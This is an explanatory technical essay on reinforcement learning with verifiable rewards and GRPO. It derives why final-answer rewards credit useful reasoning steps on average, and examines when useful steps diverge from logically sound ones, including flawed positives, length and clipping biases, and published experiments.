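# Whether final-answer rewards credit correct reasoning steps on average

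## Final-answer rewards and the difference between a useful step and a sound one

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises and coding tasks. The model writes out its reasoning, followed by a final answer. A program compares the answer with a stored one, but no part of the procedure checks the reasoning. The training algorithm then makes the text of successful responses more likely and the text of unsuccessful responses less likely.

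The method spread quickly after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its R1 model in 2025. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one was enough for the model to start reasoning step by step, checking its work and correcting its errors without being instructed to. Rewarding answers had apparently improved the reasoning that came before them.

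One explanation is that sound reasoning reaches correct answers more often than flawed reasoning does, so rewarding correct answers will reward sound steps over enough attempts. It follows algebraically that the average update from final-answer rewards equals one computed from the value of each separate step. That valuable steps tend to be sound is a claim about how models reason, and it can fail because a step can help a model reach the right answer without being valid.

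### One round of training

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. A *rollout* is one complete response sampled from the policy, made of reasoning steps and a final answer. The boundaries between steps are a matter of convention. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) split the text at blank lines in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*.

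A round of training then goes like this:

1. The algorithm takes a problem and samples a group of rollouts from the current policy.
2. A checker extracts the final answer from each rollout and compares it with the reference answer. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. This is an *outcome reward*: it depends only on whether the final answer is correct.
3. The algorithm converts the rewards into one weight per rollout, positive if the rollout did better than its group's average and negative if it did worse.
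4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that every token in a positively weighted rollout becomes more probable in its context, and every token in a negatively weighted rollout becomes less probable. This update is the *policy gradient*.

The next round samples fresh rollouts from the adjusted policy.

The most common recipe for the weights is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). If the group contains G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the weight of rollout i, known as its advantage, is

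Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁…r_G) / (standard deviation of r₁…r_G).

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* illustrates this with a group of five rollouts, three correct and two wrong. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +0.82 and each wrong one gets −1.22. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses rewards of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, which gives the same advantages because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. If all five rollouts succeed, or all five fail, every advantage is zero and the problem's rewards contribute no signal. Larger groups make the mean a steadier estimate of how well the model does on the problem. The DeepSeek team sampled 64 rollouts per question, while the experiments in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) used eight.

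Working versions of GRPO usually add two restraints on how much the model changes, neither of which depends on whether a reasoning step is valid. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far in a single update, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a frozen reference copy.

The coarseness of the signal matters most for the argument. GRPO gives the same number to every token of a rollout, even one two thousand tokens long. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe this as a uniform broadcast in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*. *Intern-Med* (2026), a paper on medical reasoning, gives a clinical example. A response may extract the evidence correctly and then misjudge which of several diseases fits it, and GRPO gives both steps the same credit.

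The alternative is *process supervision*, which gives feedback on individual reasoning steps. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of this. A second model scores the end of every step, the algorithm normalises those scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that point onward. (In that paper a learned reward model also scored the outcomes; the plain answer checker became standard afterwards.) The obstacle is the cost of the labels. Checking a final answer costs almost nothing, but somebody has to judge the steps before a model can learn to score them, and Zhang and colleagues describe human annotation as expensive and slow.

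### The value of a step

Although GRPO never scores a step, each step does have a well-defined effect on the chance of success. Take a *state* s to be the problem plus everything the model has written so far. Three quantities follow, all of them standard in reinforcement learning:

- The *step value* V(s) is the probability that the current model reaches a correct answer from s.
- The *action value* Q(s, a) is the probability that it does so if its next step is a and it carries on as usual from there.
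- The *step advantage* is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

V is the average Q of the possible next steps, weighted by how often the model takes each one, so a positive step advantage means that the step is better than the model's average step from the same position. The definition is simpler for language than for a field like robotics, because taking a step just appends it to the text, with no randomness involved. Q(s, a) is therefore the V of the longer text. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, use this to write a token's advantage as the change in success probability from before the token to after it. *TPPO* (2026), which proposes a different training algorithm, gives the same definition.

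The word "advantage" now has two meanings. GRPO computes the advantage Aᵢ of a whole rollout from the rewards, but it never computes the step advantage A(s, a), which applies to a single step. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), tries to estimate V at intermediate points in a rollout, using a second network typically about as large as the model. GRPO was invented to avoid the memory and computation that this second network requires.

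Monte Carlo estimation approximates V at a given point by having the model finish the solution many times from there and counting how often it gets the answer right.

### Useful steps and sound steps

A step is *useful* if it raises the current model's chance of a correct answer, meaning that its step advantage is positive. A step is *sound* if it is logically valid given the problem and the earlier steps, and *flawed* otherwise. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) make nearly the same distinction, calling the two properties utility and validity, and stress that neither guarantees the other.

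To see why, suppose a small model has to compute 36 × 25, which is 900, and gets it right 70% of the time. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Step | Text before it | Sound? | V before | V after | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 × 25 = 9 × 100 | none | yes | 0.70 | 0.98 | +0.28 |
| 36 × 25 = 30.5² − 5.5² | none | yes | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.50 |
| 36 × 20 = 740 | none | no | 0.70 | 0.05 | −0.65 |
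| 36 × 5 = 160 | 36 × 20 = 740 | no | 0.05 | 0.95 | +0.90 |
| 36 × 5 = 180 | 36 × 20 = 740 | yes | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.04 |

Rewriting the product as a difference of squares is valid, and anyone who can square 30.5 will get 930.25 − 30.25 = 900. This model usually can't square 30.5, so the valid first step lowers its chance of reaching the correct answer.

A wrong step can also be useful when it cancels an earlier error. Once the model has written 740 instead of 720, the correct continuation, 180, leads to a wrong answer of 920. The wrong continuation, 160, is 20 too low, which offsets the earlier error and gives the correct answer, 900. At that point the flawed step is very useful and the sound step is slightly harmful. Going back to correct the 740 would be better than either, but this model hardly ever does so. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) note more generally in *When Is Compositional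 Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* that later steps may compensate for earlier wrong ones.

This example contains two different problems. In a group with three successes out of five, the rollout with the cancelling errors receives +0.82 on every token, including the tokens of "36 × 20 = 740", a step that nearly always ends in failure. That credit is noise, and over many rollouts the failures outweigh the rare success, so training makes the 740 less likely. More sampling does not correct the credit for the 160 that follows, because its step advantage really is positive and even a perfect estimate would reinforce it.

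A step's usefulness also depends on the model that continues from it, while its soundness does not. A stronger model would lose nothing by starting with the difference of squares, so the same step's advantage would rise from −0.50 to about zero. This has caused problems for researchers who used Monte Carlo estimates as a cheap way to label soundness, typically marking a step as correct if at least one sampled completion reached the right answer. According to *SCAN* (2025), such labels measure the potential of the model that writes the completions rather than the correctness of the step. *GenPRM* (2025) describes the resulting error on hard problems, where the completing model often misses the answer even after a correct step.

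To measure how much the difference matters, Zhang and colleagues labelled the same 860,000 solutions in two ways, once by Monte Carlo estimation and once by asking a large language model whether each step was correct, and trained a step-scoring model on each set of labels. They then tested both on ProcessBench, a benchmark that asks for the first erroneous step in a solution, if there is one. The model trained on Monte Carlo labels scored 40.1 out of 100, and the one trained on language-model labels scored 46.5. A third model, trained on only 264,000 human-labelled examples, scored 56.5. The order reversed when the task was to pick the best of eight candidate solutions by final answer, with 65.9% for Monte Carlo labels, 65.3% for language-model labels and 64.9% for human ones. The gaps on this second task are too small to support a conclusion, but the larger ones on ProcessBench suggest that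 learning to predict success does not by itself teach a model to find mistakes.

Soundness also has borderline cases. In the multiplication, the closing line 740 + 160 = 900 is sound by the definition above because it follows from the earlier lines, but it rests on two errors. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their Monte Carlo data by discarding everything after the first step labelled incorrect. A response that states the right answer with no working is also hard to classify, since it contains nothing false. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, handle this case by requiring a correct chain of reasoning to be complete as well as logically accurate. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends mechanical checks wherever they exist, such as recomputing the arithmetic or running a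 proof checker, and treats a judge's rubric-based verdicts as weaker evidence. Most natural-language reasoning can't be fully checked mechanically, so claims about soundness at scale tend to depend on a judge.

### The question

The rollout that reaches 900 by way of 740 and 160 is a *flawed positive*, which Ding and colleagues define as a rollout whose predicted answer matches the reference answer but that has at least one logically invalid step. Their examples include guessing the answer and skipping parts of the argument. Before any further training, 20–40% of the correct rollouts from the three models they examined were flawed positives. An outcome reward cannot distinguish these from correct rollouts with sound reasoning throughout.

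The question is whether training on a signal that depends only on usefulness makes soundness more common, and if so under what conditions. A rise in accuracy does not settle this, because both sound rollouts and flawed positives end in correct answers. Suppose a model goes from 40% correct to 80% correct, and flawed positives make up 30% of its correct rollouts both before and after. Fully sound solutions have doubled, from 28% of all rollouts to 56%, but a correct answer is still just as likely to come from a flawed derivation. Whether this counts as better reasoning depends on whether one cares about the share of all rollouts that are sound or the share of correct rollouts that are sound, and disputes over outcome rewards are sometimes only about which measure to use.

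Researchers have given three broad answers. Wen and colleagues hold that final-answer rewards favour sound reasoning on average, because it reaches correct answers more often than flawed reasoning does. Barzilai and colleagues hold that training favours whatever reaches the answer, so it recovers the correct steps only where they improve the current model's chances of getting there. A third view, which draws on methods that Lee and Hockenmaier survey, is that a model trained only on outcomes already contains step-level rewards, which one can calculate by comparing the probabilities that it and the model it started from give to the same piece of text.

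## Why the average gradient from final answers equals a gradient from step values

GRPO assigns the same number to every token of a rollout, but averaged over all the rollouts the model might have written, the credit each step receives equals its step advantage. This result is older than language models. Williams (1992) proved in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* that giving every action in a sequence the same final reward produces the right update on average. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, expressed the same kind of update in terms of the values of individual actions.

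### The derivation

We write s₀ for the problem, aₜ for the model's step number t (counting from zero), and sₜ for the problem plus all the text before that step. The policy gives the step a probability π(aₜ | sₜ). R is the outcome reward, 1 or 0, and J is its average over the current policy's rollouts, or the model's success rate. Training should move the parameters along the gradient ∇J, the direction in which J rises fastest.

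J is a sum over every possible rollout of the rollout's probability P times its reward. Differentiating it gives a sum of terms R∇P. Nobody can list every rollout, and the sum isn't an average that sampling could estimate. The identity ∇P = P ∇log P turns it into one:

∇J = E[R ∇log P],

where E is the average over rollouts sampled from the policy. P is the product of the step probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. In robotics P would also contain the behaviour of the environment, but Shen and colleagues note that those factors don't depend on the model's parameters and so drop out. Writing gₜ for ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ), the direction that makes step t more probable, we get

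(1) ∇J = E[R (g₀ + g₁ + g₂ + …)].

This is Williams's version of REINFORCE for episodes with a single reward at the end. He described it as "essentially spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times" and reported that it was especially slow in simulations.

Now take the term R gₜ for one particular step, and hold fixed both sₜ and aₜ. That fixes gₜ as well. The only thing still varying is what the model writes afterwards, and the average of R over those continuations is the probability of success after taking the step, Q(sₜ, aₜ). So Q can replace R:

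(2) ∇J = E[Σₜ Q(sₜ, aₜ) gₜ].

Sutton and colleagues proved the general form, the policy gradient theorem, which also covers random environments and rewards that arrive along the way.

The next move is to subtract V. The probabilities of all the possible next steps add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients add up to zero. Since π ∇log π = ∇π, this means that gₜ averages to zero over the model's choices at sₜ. Multiplying gₜ by a quantity that depends only on sₜ still gives zero on average, and V(sₜ) is such a quantity. Hence

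(3) ∇J = E[Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) gₜ],

with A = Q − V, the step advantage. Any other function of sₜ would have served. As Sutton and colleagues point out, the choice leaves the expected gradient alone but can change its variance a great deal. A bad guess at V, when it serves only as a baseline, makes individual updates noisier without shifting their average.

A fourth line shows what is inside the number that a whole rollout receives. For text, Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the V of the longer text, so each step advantage is V after the step minus V before it. Adding these up along a rollout cancels everything in the middle. At the end the answer is settled and V equals R, which leaves

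(4) R − V(s₀) = A(s₀, a₀) + A(s₁, a₁) + A(s₂, a₂) + …

In the rollout that reached 900 through two cancelling errors, the two wrong lines have advantages of −0.65 and +0.90. The closing line raises V from 0.95 to 1, so its advantage is +0.05. The three advantages add up to 0.30, which is the reward of 1 minus the starting value V(s₀) of 0.70. A uniform update with V(s₀) as its baseline assigns +0.30 to every step, which doesn't match the advantage of any of them.

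Averaging corrects this because it removes the other steps' advantages from step t's credit, leaving only A(sₜ, aₜ). The earlier steps' advantages are already fixed at sₜ, so their products with gₜ average to zero because gₜ does. The later steps' advantages average to zero themselves, because V is by definition the average Q of the steps the model might take next.

### The language-model version

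Pang and Wang restate the argument for language models in two propositions. They treat every token as an action, but the argument is essentially the same because a step's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities and, by the cancellation in line (4), a step's advantage is the sum of its tokens' advantages.

Their Proposition 1 concerns training with exact values at every point. The policy gradient is then line (3), with each token's change in success probability as its weight. Proposition 2 concerns GRPO. If p is the model's success rate on a problem, then for large groups

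average GRPO update ≈ ∇J / √(p(1 − p)).

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the reward, which rescales the gradient in Proposition 1 without changing its direction. The proof leaves out clipping and the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

Both propositions are mathematically close to earlier work. Proposition 1 is the 1999 theorem applied to text, and Chen, Zhong and colleagues had already shown in *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) that the GRPO estimator converges to the gradient divided by the reward's standard deviation. Pang and Wang add an interpretation in which a state with success probability p still lacks −log p bits of information about the answer, and a token that raises p to p′ supplies log(p′/p) bits. They use this to explain why their models came to prefer deriving a solution over guessing and checking, since a derivation rules out many candidates at once.

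### A worked example

Suppose a model writes 100 rollouts for one problem. Sixty begin with a sound step, and 48 of those reach the correct answer. The other 40 begin with a flawed step, and 12 of those reach it. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity we treat the frequencies as the true probabilities.

The mean reward is 0.60, so every step in a successful attempt receives 1 − 0.60 = +0.4, and every step in a failed attempt receives 0 − 0.60 = −0.6.

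| First step | Answer | Rollouts | Credit per rollout | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound | correct | 48 | +0.4 | +19.2 |
| sound | wrong | 12 | −0.6 | −7.2 |
| flawed | correct | 12 | +0.4 | +4.8 |
| flawed | wrong | 28 | −0.6 | −16.8 |

The sound step's credit totals 12.0 over 60 rollouts, an average of +0.2, and the flawed step's totals −12.0 over 40, an average of −0.3. A step's advantage is defined as the model's success rate after that step minus its overall success rate, which is 60% here. The model succeeds 80% of the time after the sound step and 30% of the time after the flawed one, so the advantages are 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2 and 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. These exactly match the average credits, even though the update penalised 12 sound starts and rewarded 12 flawed ones.

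We can also check the gradient by letting a single parameter z set the probability of a sound start through a logistic function, with a higher z making a sound start more likely. The success rate is 0.3 + 0.5 × P(sound), and its slope in z is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12. In this setup g is +0.4 for a sound start and −0.6 for a flawed one. Multiplying each total credit in the table by its g and adding the results gives 7.68 − 2.88 − 2.88 + 10.08 = 12, or 0.12 per rollout. Raw rewards of 1 and 0, with no baseline, also give 0.12.

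A group of eight rollouts would rarely match this exactly, since the equality holds for the average and doesn't limit how far one batch can differ from it.

### What the average is taken over

Every E in the derivation is an average over text that the current model writes, including the text before the step, the step itself, and what follows. The 80% in the example is therefore the current model's success rate when it finishes the solution itself. A position the model never reaches has no weight in the average, even if it would be instructive.

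One reason step values change during training is that V depends on the mix of steps the model takes. Suppose training raises the share of sound starts from 60% to 90% and changes nothing else. V at the start becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, so the sound step's advantage shrinks from +0.2 to +0.05 and the flawed step's advantage falls from −0.3 to −0.45.

The other reason is that Q depends on how well the model continues. In the original mix, suppose the model learns to notice the flawed first step and work around it, so that 32 of those 40 rollouts succeed instead of 12. Both starts now lead to success 80% of the time, so both advantages are zero. The outcome reward no longer discourages the flawed step, even though it is still flawed. This somewhat weakens the hope that outcome rewards will clean up the reasoning, because they discourage errors less as the model gets better at recovering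 from them.

The gradient gives the best direction only for a very small change to the current parameters, so the next round has to estimate a new one. Following it on average doesn't guarantee a good end point. Williams discusses a simple two-action learning rule whose expected movement is always towards the better action, but which can settle permanently on the worse one. He compares it to a random walk that drifts towards one barrier but can still hit the other.

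In a neural network, a step with positive credit may still become less likely after a round of training. Its positive advantage produces an update that would make it more probable, but all steps share the same parameters, so the updates for other steps and other problems can outweigh it.

### What training code does to the equality

When rewards are 0 or 1, many ways of reweighting rollouts leave the direction of a problem's average gradient unchanged. Suppose an algorithm gives correct rollouts on a problem an average weight of w and wrong ones an average weight of −v. This is equivalent to weighting rollouts by −v + (w + v)R. The constant −v drops out for the same reason V did, leaving (w + v) times the true gradient for the problem. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) sorts many published variants in a similar way, separating a factor that depends on the problem's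 success rate from the choice of baseline.

GRPO uses the group's mean reward as its baseline. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) observe in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* that this mean includes the rollout's own reward. The baseline therefore depends on the response it helps to score, which biases the gradient. Averaging only the other rollouts' rewards avoids this. For ordinary success rates, the bias is harmless because it only rescales the gradient. With G rollouts in a group, subtracting the full mean gives exactly (G − 1)/G times the estimate from subtracting the others' mean, so a group of eight gives seven eighths of the unbiased estimate.

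Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, describe a larger distortion among groups that contain both successes and failures, the only groups that produce an update. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, a correct answer should earn 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, but in a group of eight it earns at most 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, when it is the only success. They prove that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the error, and their correction for it improved results on mathematics benchmarks. The error changes how strongly a problem counts, but it doesn't favor one step over another for the same problem. Unanimous groups contribute zero whether or not the algorithm keeps them, and the shortfall affects correct rollouts equally whatever steps they contain.

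Division by the standard deviation works the same way within a problem. In the example, the standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4), about 0.49, so dividing by it turns the average credits of +0.2 and −0.3 into +0.41 and −0.61. Pang and Wang put the sampling error from estimating the mean and standard deviation at order 1/√G. After accounting for the overall scale, *SocialRL* (2026) derives a systematic correction of order 1/G. By the argument about w and v, even this correction changes only the length of a single problem's average gradient when rewards are binary.

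Across problems, the division changes how much each problem counts. A problem that the model solves half the time gets a factor of 2, and one that it solves 1% of the time gets a factor of about 10. Decugis and colleagues' comparison of objectives shows that GRPO in effect maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average success rate p. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias. It can change whether training encourages a habit that recurs across problems. For example, a habit might be equally common in both problems, with an advantage of +0.03 on the half-solved one and −0.01 on the hard one. Its total is positive under plain averaging. After the division, the terms become +0.06 and −0.10, so the total is negative and training discourages the habit.

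#### Length

The full GRPO objective also divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens. This can alter the credit for steps within a single problem, because a rollout's length depends on what the model writes and so can't be factored out of the average as a constant. According to *RL in Name Only?* (2025), the division gives each token a larger reward in short correct answers and a smaller penalty in long wrong ones. In the paper's experiments, training on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone, which is consistent with a weaker penalty on long wrong answers.

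In the example, suppose the 28 failures after a flawed start take 2,000 tokens each and all other rollouts take 500. Those failures then get a quarter of their original penalty relative to the other rollouts, which raises the flawed step's average credit from −0.3 to (4.8 − 4.2)/40, about +0.015. Training still favours the sound step, whose credit stays at +0.2, but the gap falls from 0.5 to 0.185. Other lengths can reverse the order. If the 12 lucky successes after a flawed start take 200 tokens each and all other rollouts take 2,000, the flawed step averages +0.78 on the same relative scale, above the sound step's +0.2.

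The rambling pattern is the more realistic of the two. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that incorrect responses tended to be longer than correct ones in a small Qwen model trained with GRPO's normalisation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found the same division by length in several open-source implementations of PPO, although the published objective doesn't include it. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues show in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that unequal weights within a group also bias the update on text that the rollouts share.

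The problem is easy to fix. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token gets the same divisor. Dr. GRPO, the variant proposed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, drops both the length division and the division by the standard deviation. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), training a one-billion-parameter model without either division gave accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, against 0.526 for standard GRPO, a difference no larger than the spread between runs. Those runs lasted only 80 training steps and the comparison measured accuracy, so it can't rule out an effect on which reasoning steps the model learns to write.

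#### Reused samples and clipping

Sampling rollouts takes a lot of compute, so training code often makes several updates from one batch. The clipping rule has no effect on the first update, and Chen and colleagues show that the gradient of the clipped objective is then the plain policy gradient. From the second update on, the rollouts come from a slightly older model. The algorithm multiplies each token's credit by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, which corrects for the change in that token's probability but not for changes in how often the model reaches that point or how it continues afterwards. The credit therefore reflects the step's value under the older model.

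Clipping can make the average credit for a sound step negative. It removes the gradient from a positively weighted token once its ratio exceeds 1 + ε, and from a negatively weighted one once its ratio drops below 1 − ε. Suppose ε = 0.2 and, for simplicity, the first step is one token. When the probability of the sound first step has risen from 0.60 to just over 0.72, clipping removes its 48 positive contributions but keeps its 12 negative ones, so its average credit is about −0.14. This stops the policy from moving too far on old data, but the average credit no longer resembles a step advantage. The drift penalty also pulls the policy towards the reference model, regardless of the rewards.

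Finally, the optimiser determines how the gradient changes the parameters. Most training uses Adam or a variant of it, which rescales each parameter's change according to the recent size of its gradients. Decugis and colleagues find that when failures carry more weight than successes, this rescaling raises the probability of tokens that the model never samples. By the argument about w and v, the extra weight on failures should change only the length of the average gradient for each problem, but with Adam it changes what the model learns.

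### What the equality establishes

The derivation shows that a single reward for a whole response can distinguish its good steps from its bad ones, at least in the average update. This answers a common objection to outcome rewards. It also limits what some forms of process supervision can add. Scoring every step with its exact advantage would reduce noise but leave the average gradient unchanged. Scoring steps for soundness would generally change the average gradient.

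None of the four lines in the derivation depends on whether a step is sound. If the labels in the example were swapped, so that 60 rollouts began with the flawed step and 48 of them succeeded, the flawed step would receive a credit of +0.2. The derivation also holds for rewards unrelated to correctness. If a checker gave 1 to any answer ending in the digit 7, each step would receive credit for raising the current model's chance of producing such an answer.

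Pang and Wang's bits behave the same way, because they measure progress towards an answer the checker accepts. In the multiplication, the cancelling error 36 × 5 = 160 supplied a little over four bits, more than any other step.

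## The view that sound reasoning wins on average

The policy gradient reinforces whatever raises the chance of a correct answer, so expecting it to favour sound reasoning requires a further assumption. Wen and colleagues assume that sound reasoning reaches correct answers more often than flawed reasoning does. From this they derive that GRPO makes sound reasoning more common, even in a model that starts out mostly guessing.

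Proponents of this view classify whole responses rather than single steps. They call all the reasoning before a response's final answer a *chain*, and they count a chain as flawed if it contains any flaw.

### The theorem

For a given problem, let p be the probability that the current model writes a sound chain. Sound chains end in a correct answer with probability α and flawed chains with probability β. The premise is that α > β, which Wen and colleagues first called the logical coherence assumption and renamed the "Logic Prior" in the version they published at ICLR 2026. They also assume that the problem produces both successes and failures, and that the group of rollouts is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be close to the true values.

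The proof takes a few lines. The average reward is μ = pα + (1 − p)β. A sound chain earns α on average, which differs from μ by (1 − p)(α − β). A flawed chain earns β, which differs from μ by −p(α − β). GRPO divides by the standard deviation σ, so the average advantages are

sound chain: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

flawed chain: −p(α − β)/σ.

When α > β, sound chains have a positive average and flawed chains have a negative one. Wen and colleagues conclude that p rises in the next round and keeps rising.

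Multiple-choice questions are a good test because guessing often works on them. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that a model choosing at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, and that GRPO gives a lucky guess the same advantage as a correct answer reached by reasoning. Suppose a model answers such a question 400 times. It guesses in 360 rollouts and gets 90 right, and it reasons soundly in the other 40 and gets 28 right. Then p = 0.1, α = 0.7 and β = 0.25, and about three quarters of the correct answers are lucky guesses.

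The mean reward is 118/400 = 0.295 and σ is about 0.456, so every correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.55, whether or not it was a guess, and every wrong one gets −0.65. Guesses fail three times for each success, so their advantage averages −0.10, while that of the sound chains averages +0.89. Most of the reward in this example goes to guesses, but their average advantage is still negative because it depends on how often each kind of chain succeeds, not on its share of the successes.

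However, the reward of a single rollout is weak evidence that its reasoning is sound. Wen and colleagues split the variance σ² into a part due to the difference between sound and flawed chains, (α − β)²p(1 − p), and a part due to luck among chains of the same kind. In the example, the first part is 0.018 out of 0.208, or about 9%. In their ideal case, where α = 1 and β = 0, luck plays no role and a sound chain at p = 0.1 would get an advantage of +3.

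Like the policy gradient, this algebra does not depend on the label meaning "sound". If long responses succeed more often than short ones, the same formulas give long responses a positive average advantage. The only part of the argument specific to reasoning is therefore the premise that sound reasoning succeeds more often than unsound reasoning.

### Why sound chains should succeed more often

Wen and colleagues present α > β as a belief that pre-training on enough text gives a model the knowledge and logic for its correct reasoning to lead to correct answers. A simpler argument also supports it. Valid reasoning from correct premises, carried through to the end, can't reach a wrong answer, so a sound chain fails only for reasons outside the logic, such as running out of tokens or miscopying the result. A flawed chain reaches the right answer only by luck, and a blind guess is rarely right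 when the answer can be any whole number up to 999.

Flawed chains are seldom blind guesses, however, and one of Wen and colleagues' case studies shows how they can reach the right answer. The problem, from a 2024 American high-school competition, concerns rhombuses ABCD that are centred on the origin and have all four corners on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1. It asks for the greatest number that is less than BD² for every such rhombus. A Qwen model with no reinforcement learning treated the rhombus as a square with diagonal a and put a corner at (a/2, a/2), although a/2 is the corner's distance from the centre. A square on this hyperbola has BD² = 960, but the misplaced corner halved that to 480, which happens to be the correct answer.

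Whether the premise holds depends on what counts as a correct chain. The 2026 version defines it as one that expresses "necessary and accurate logics that lead to the ground truth". Such a chain will nearly always end in the right answer, so α is high almost by definition. If a chain only needs valid steps to be correct, α > β is an empirical claim that can be false for a particular model and problem. For example, the small model that started 36 × 25 with a difference of squares began validly but succeeded only 20% of the time, so a sloppy method that worked 40% of the time would have done better.

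Wen and colleagues expect the gap to widen during training as sound reasoning spreads across problems, which raises α, and spurious habits fade, which lowers β. The fall in β is more doubtful, because β rises if the model gets better at recovering from its own mistakes.

They also concede that the premise may fail. Pre-training can leave a model with biases and factual errors that appear in reasoning chains with correct answers, and GRPO would then reinforce them. They suspect that this is why DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which went straight from pre-training to outcome rewards, mixed languages and wrote text that was hard to read. The example is not ideal, since a proof that switches from English to Chinese halfway through may be valid. They similarly suggest that pure outcome training worked less well on a 32-billion-parameter model than imitating a stronger model's solutions because the smaller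 model started with worse values of p, α and β. In practice, they write, one often has to fine-tune a model on good reasoning first.

α and β are about equal, and both advantages vanish, when the answer hardly depends on the written reasoning. This fits the finding in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) that training can raise accuracy without shaping the written reasoning. Barzilai and colleagues study conditions under which the inequality reverses. The theorem covers only the problems in the training set. Wen and colleagues also observed improvement on new problems, but they state that they have no guarantee of it.

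### Credit inside a chain

A positive average over sound chains does not guarantee a positive average for each valid step in them. Suppose 40 of 100 rollouts are sound. Thirty of these take a short route, and 29 get the answer. The other ten take a longer route that is equally valid but usually exhausts the token limit, and only three get the answer. Of the 60 flawed rollouts, 24 get the answer. Then α = 0.8, β = 0.4 and the mean reward is 0.56. Before the division by σ, sound chains average +0.24 and flawed chains −0.16, as the theorem requires. But the sound chains that take the long route average 0.30 − 0.56 = −0.26, which is lower than the average for flawed chains. If the long route's opening step appears only in those ten rollouts, training makes that valid step less likely.

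Pang and Wang's argument about bits applies to individual steps. If N candidate answers include M correct ones, finding a correct one takes log(N/M) bits of information, so a model with a limited number of tokens must gain enough bits per token. *Derivation*, which uses the structure of the problem, gains bits faster than *enumeration*, which tries complete candidates one at a time.

Suppose a problem's only correct answer is a six-digit string, so there are a million candidates, and the model has room to test 1,000 of them. If it only guesses, it succeeds 0.1% of the time. Working out one digit first leaves 100,000 candidates and raises its chance of success to 1%, and working out a second raises it to 10%. These two steps have advantages of +0.009 and +0.09, while testing one more wrong candidate barely changes the chance of success. Outcome rewards will therefore credit the derivation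 on average, even though no one has labelled it as the better method.

In the example, each digit supplies the same 3.3 bits, but the second earns ten times as much credit as the first. Pang and Wang acknowledge that information and credit match only to first order. For small changes, the credit is roughly the information multiplied by the current chance of success, so even an excellent first step on a very hard problem earns almost no credit. The argument is therefore better at explaining why training would strengthen a strategy that sometimes works than at explaining how that strategy first arises.

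#### The string-inversion experiment

Pang and Wang tested this on a task where they could tell derivation from enumeration. The model receives the source code of a function on digit strings and a target output, and has to find inputs that produce the target. For example, a function might replace each digit with the rounded-down average of itself and its neighbour. Many inputs can give the same output, and the training problems required two of them for each target of four to six digits. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18 such functions for 200 updates, with 16 rollouts per problem, and checked answers by running the function. Another language model labelled each response as derivation or enumeration. Its labels matched the researchers' own on 96 of 100 sampled responses.

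On familiar kinds of problem, including functions held out from training, the trained model used derivation in 85% of its responses and was about 90% accurate. Accuracy stayed above 80% under a mild shift, which asked for three to six inputs instead of two. On the three harder shifts (longer targets, longer targets with more inputs, and functions that change the length of the string), the model used derivation in less than 50% of its responses. Accuracy on the length-changing functions was 6%. In most failures, the model kept trying strings in a loop until it reached the token limit.

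Pang and Wang then mixed in an equal number of problems with exactly one solution, using reversible functions such as "reverse the string and add 1 to every digit". These problems are less like the hard tests, which ask for several solutions, but derivation on the length-changing functions still rose from 48% to 92%. Across three pairs of runs, it averaged 93% with the added problems and 48% without them. Pang and Wang attribute the rise to a larger difference in credit between the strategies, because enumeration almost never finds a unique solution. Two other changes that should also increase this difference, a tighter token limit and extra constraints on the digits, made derivation more common too. Adding more functions with multiple solutions did not help, so variety alone doesn't explain the result.

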